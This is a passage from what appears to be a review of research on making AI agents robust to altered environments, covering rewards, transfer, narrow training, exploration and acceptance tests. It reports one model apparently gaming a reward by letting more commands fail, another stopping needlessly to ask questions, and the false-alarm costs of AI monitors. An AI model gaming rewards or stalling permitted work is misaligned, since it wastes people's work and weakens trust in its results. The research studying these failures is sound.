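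Under the second reward, a successful run could score higher if a command failed along the way. A successful run with no failed commands scored 1. If a command failed and the model then labelled a diagnosis and tried two new fixes, a successful run gained 0.1 for each fix and lost 0.05 for the failure, for a total of 1.15. Singh and colleagues had prevented only unsuccessful runs from gaining this way. This incentive may be why the share of commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%.

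Rewards triggered by error codes also do nothing for silent changes, where the command appears to work.

### Does the training carry over to new kinds of change?

Some of the gains in AGNI may be specific to the kinds of changes AGNI tends to make to tasks. Scores on the harder TB-Lite tasks are too low to tell whether this is so. Even the larger Qwen3-14B solved only 5.5% of the altered TB-Lite tasks after training that included altered tasks, compared with 2.9% after ordinary training.

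Lv and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the benefit of training can be specific to one kind of change. Altered runs made up 30% of the examples their small model learned to imitate. Some had unexpected tool replies, some were impossible tasks, and some had renamed or reworded tools. The first three columns of results show how many points of accuracy the model lost compared with ordinary tasks. The last shows how often it correctly reported that a task was impossible.

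| Altered runs in training | Familiar tool forbidden | Reply recommends another tool | Order of tools reversed | Impossible task reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 45.3 | 28.0 | 0.2% |
| Unexpected replies | 30.1 | 3.2 | 27.0 | 1.7% |
| Impossible tasks | 38.9 | 36.5 | 31.7 | 99.2% |
| Renamed tools | 14.9 | 34.2 | 10.6 | 2.1% |
| All three | 4.1 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 99.6% |

Training on impossible tasks taught the model to report impossible tasks but taught it little else. Training on unexpected replies nearly eliminated the loss when a reply recommended another tool, but the model could not cope when a tool failed permanently. Some of the benefit carried over, since training on renamed tools also helped when the order was reversed. Testing each fix only on the kind of change it was trained on would have made all three look successful.

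In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on tasks with noisy text, confusing duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions. They then tested it on errors that occur when a tool runs, which they had deliberately left out of training. These errors reduced its performance by 23.1 points, compared with 31.5 points for a model trained only on ordinary tasks. Accuracy on ordinary tasks was the same for both models.

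The training did carry over, but mainly by making the model more persistent. The newly trained model gave up without another call in 34.2% of its failures, down from 47.0%. Only the first call failed in this test, so trying again was the right response. If the fault were permanent, the same persistence could lead the model to retry uselessly, as weak agents already do.

In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues left misleading descriptions out of training. Accuracy on tasks with such descriptions still rose from 18.8% to 23.0%, but it reached 30.3% when training included them. Practice with other kinds of change therefore produced about a third of the improvement.

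Training agents in imperfect environments doesn't have to harm their performance on ordinary tasks. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) reports gains on standard, noise-free benchmarks too.

### Narrow training

Training on a narrow set of tasks can make an agent less responsive to what it discovers. Engländer and colleagues trained copies of Command A Reasoning either on AppWorld's everyday jobs or on a broader range of terminal tasks, then tested both on AppWorld with planted solutions. The narrowly trained copies solved more tasks on a single attempt (44.2%, against 34.5%) but interacted with the planted solutions less often (3.7%, against 6.3%). They solved slightly fewer tasks within ten attempts (65.8%, against 69.0%), which suggests they kept trying the same few approaches.

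The evidence from other benchmarks is weaker. On Terminal-Bench, the narrowly trained copies also interacted with the solution less often, but mainly because they found it less often. In runs where they found it, both groups interacted with it a little over 60% of the time. On SWE-bench, a copy trained on similar software repairs interacted with the solution more often than the copy trained on terminal tasks (21.5% vs. 14.8%). Training on the kind of work an agent will do is therefore not harmful in itself.

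Engländer and colleagues also tried three ways of training agents to respond to what they find. They selected examples where the agent explored first, removed and restored files during a run, and inserted misleading turns that the agent had to recover from. None of these increased interaction, possibly because an agent can ignore a planted solution and still succeed, whereas an agent that ignores the change in AGNI's altered tasks usually fails.

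### Exploring before acting

An agent could also explore its surroundings before it receives the task. *Look Before You Leap* tests this in three text-based simulations of household chores, science experiments and crafting. An agent explored for up to 100 steps without a goal and summarized what it learned. A fixed model, Qwen3-4B, then used the summary to do the task.

The result depended on how well the agent explored. Claude Opus 4.5 discovered 89.5% of the places, objects and other facts on a prepared list, and its summaries raised success by 8.6 points. Qwen3-4B discovered 28.5%, and its own summaries lowered success by 2.2 points. Ordinary training on tasks reduced Qwen3-4B's discoveries to 18.8%. Summaries based on only ten steps of exploration also lowered success compared with not exploring.

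Alternating between training on tasks and training on exploration raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 73.9% with task training alone to 77.2%, even when the model went straight to the task. When it explored first, the rate was 79.5%, so most of the gain came from the training rather than the extra steps. In failed runs on one of these simulations, the model trained on both repeated the same action less often (24.9%, down from 63.4%).

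Exploring is harmless in a simulation, but on a real system an agent may change something by trying things out, so it should only read during the first phase. Exploring is most useful when many tasks share an environment, because the agent has to explore only once.

### An acceptance test for a fix

To decide whether to adopt a fix, a tester can run the agent with and without it on the same tasks and compare four things. The tester should set the limits for each before anyone sees the results.

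The test needs kinds of change that weren't used to develop the fix. For training, this means leaving one kind of change out of the training data entirely, as Zhou and colleagues did, because testing on new tasks with familiar kinds of change is not enough. Similarly, if someone wrote a prompt instruction after studying failures with read-only folders, the test should include other kinds of change, such as changes to encodings or network settings.

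A test of the fix also needs the controls described earlier: unaltered tasks (some with a harmless oddity) and false surprises that the agent can check. Singh and colleagues report results on unaltered tasks but not on false surprises, so we don't know whether their trained model also became easier to mislead.

The fourth comparison covers added time and needless stops. Recent models differ greatly here. In *AutoBuddy* (2026), a simulated workplace, GPT-6.1-Sol stopped to ask a question in every run of three tasks about a risk ledger, while Claude Opus 5.5 completed them in all nine attempts. With the monitor described in *CURA* (2026), stopping at every alarm reduced the share of fully solved tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%. Handing the flagged runs to someone or something else avoided that loss.

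The acceptable number of needless stops depends on the harm they prevent. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) calculates this tradeoff for language models that review other models' work. In one comparison, showing the reviewer a detailed record of the steps reduced missed errors from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. For 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that means 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms. The record is worth showing only if a miss is at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

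The following invented results show how a fix can pass on altered tasks and fail overall.

| Measure | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Success on altered tasks, familiar kinds of change | 55% | 80% |
| Success on altered tasks, new kinds of change | 50% | 54% |
| Success on base tasks | 90% | 84% |
| Success on tasks with a false surprise | 70% | 52% |
| Needless stops on base tasks | 2% | 8% |
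| Average number of steps on base tasks | 10 | 14 |

Suppose 1,000 real tasks include 20 with a real change and 20 with a false surprise. A needless stop counts as a loss of 1, and a failure on either kind of unusual task counts as a loss of 100. After the fix, the agent fails on 3.6 more tasks with false surprises and stops needlessly about 58 more times, which adds a loss of about 418.

If all the real changes were of familiar kinds, the fix would prevent 5 failures and avoid a loss of 500, so it would be worth adopting. If they were all of new kinds, it would prevent only 0.8 failures and avoid a loss of 80, leaving the team worse off by 338 even before counting the extra steps. In that second case, a tester who used only familiar changes would wrongly adopt the fix, even if they measured everything else correctly.

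Small tests can't settle such questions. In a test of 100 tasks with new kinds of change, the 4-point gain might come from the agent solving 12 tasks it used to fail and failing 8 it used to solve. Chance could easily produce that split. An agent that never stops needlessly in 200 independent base tasks could still stop needlessly in about 1.5% of cases.

A fix that passes needs another test when the model, the harness or the kind of work changes. In the *CURA* experiments, the monitor's warning signs still worked to some extent after conditions changed, but its false-alarm rate tripled at the old threshold.
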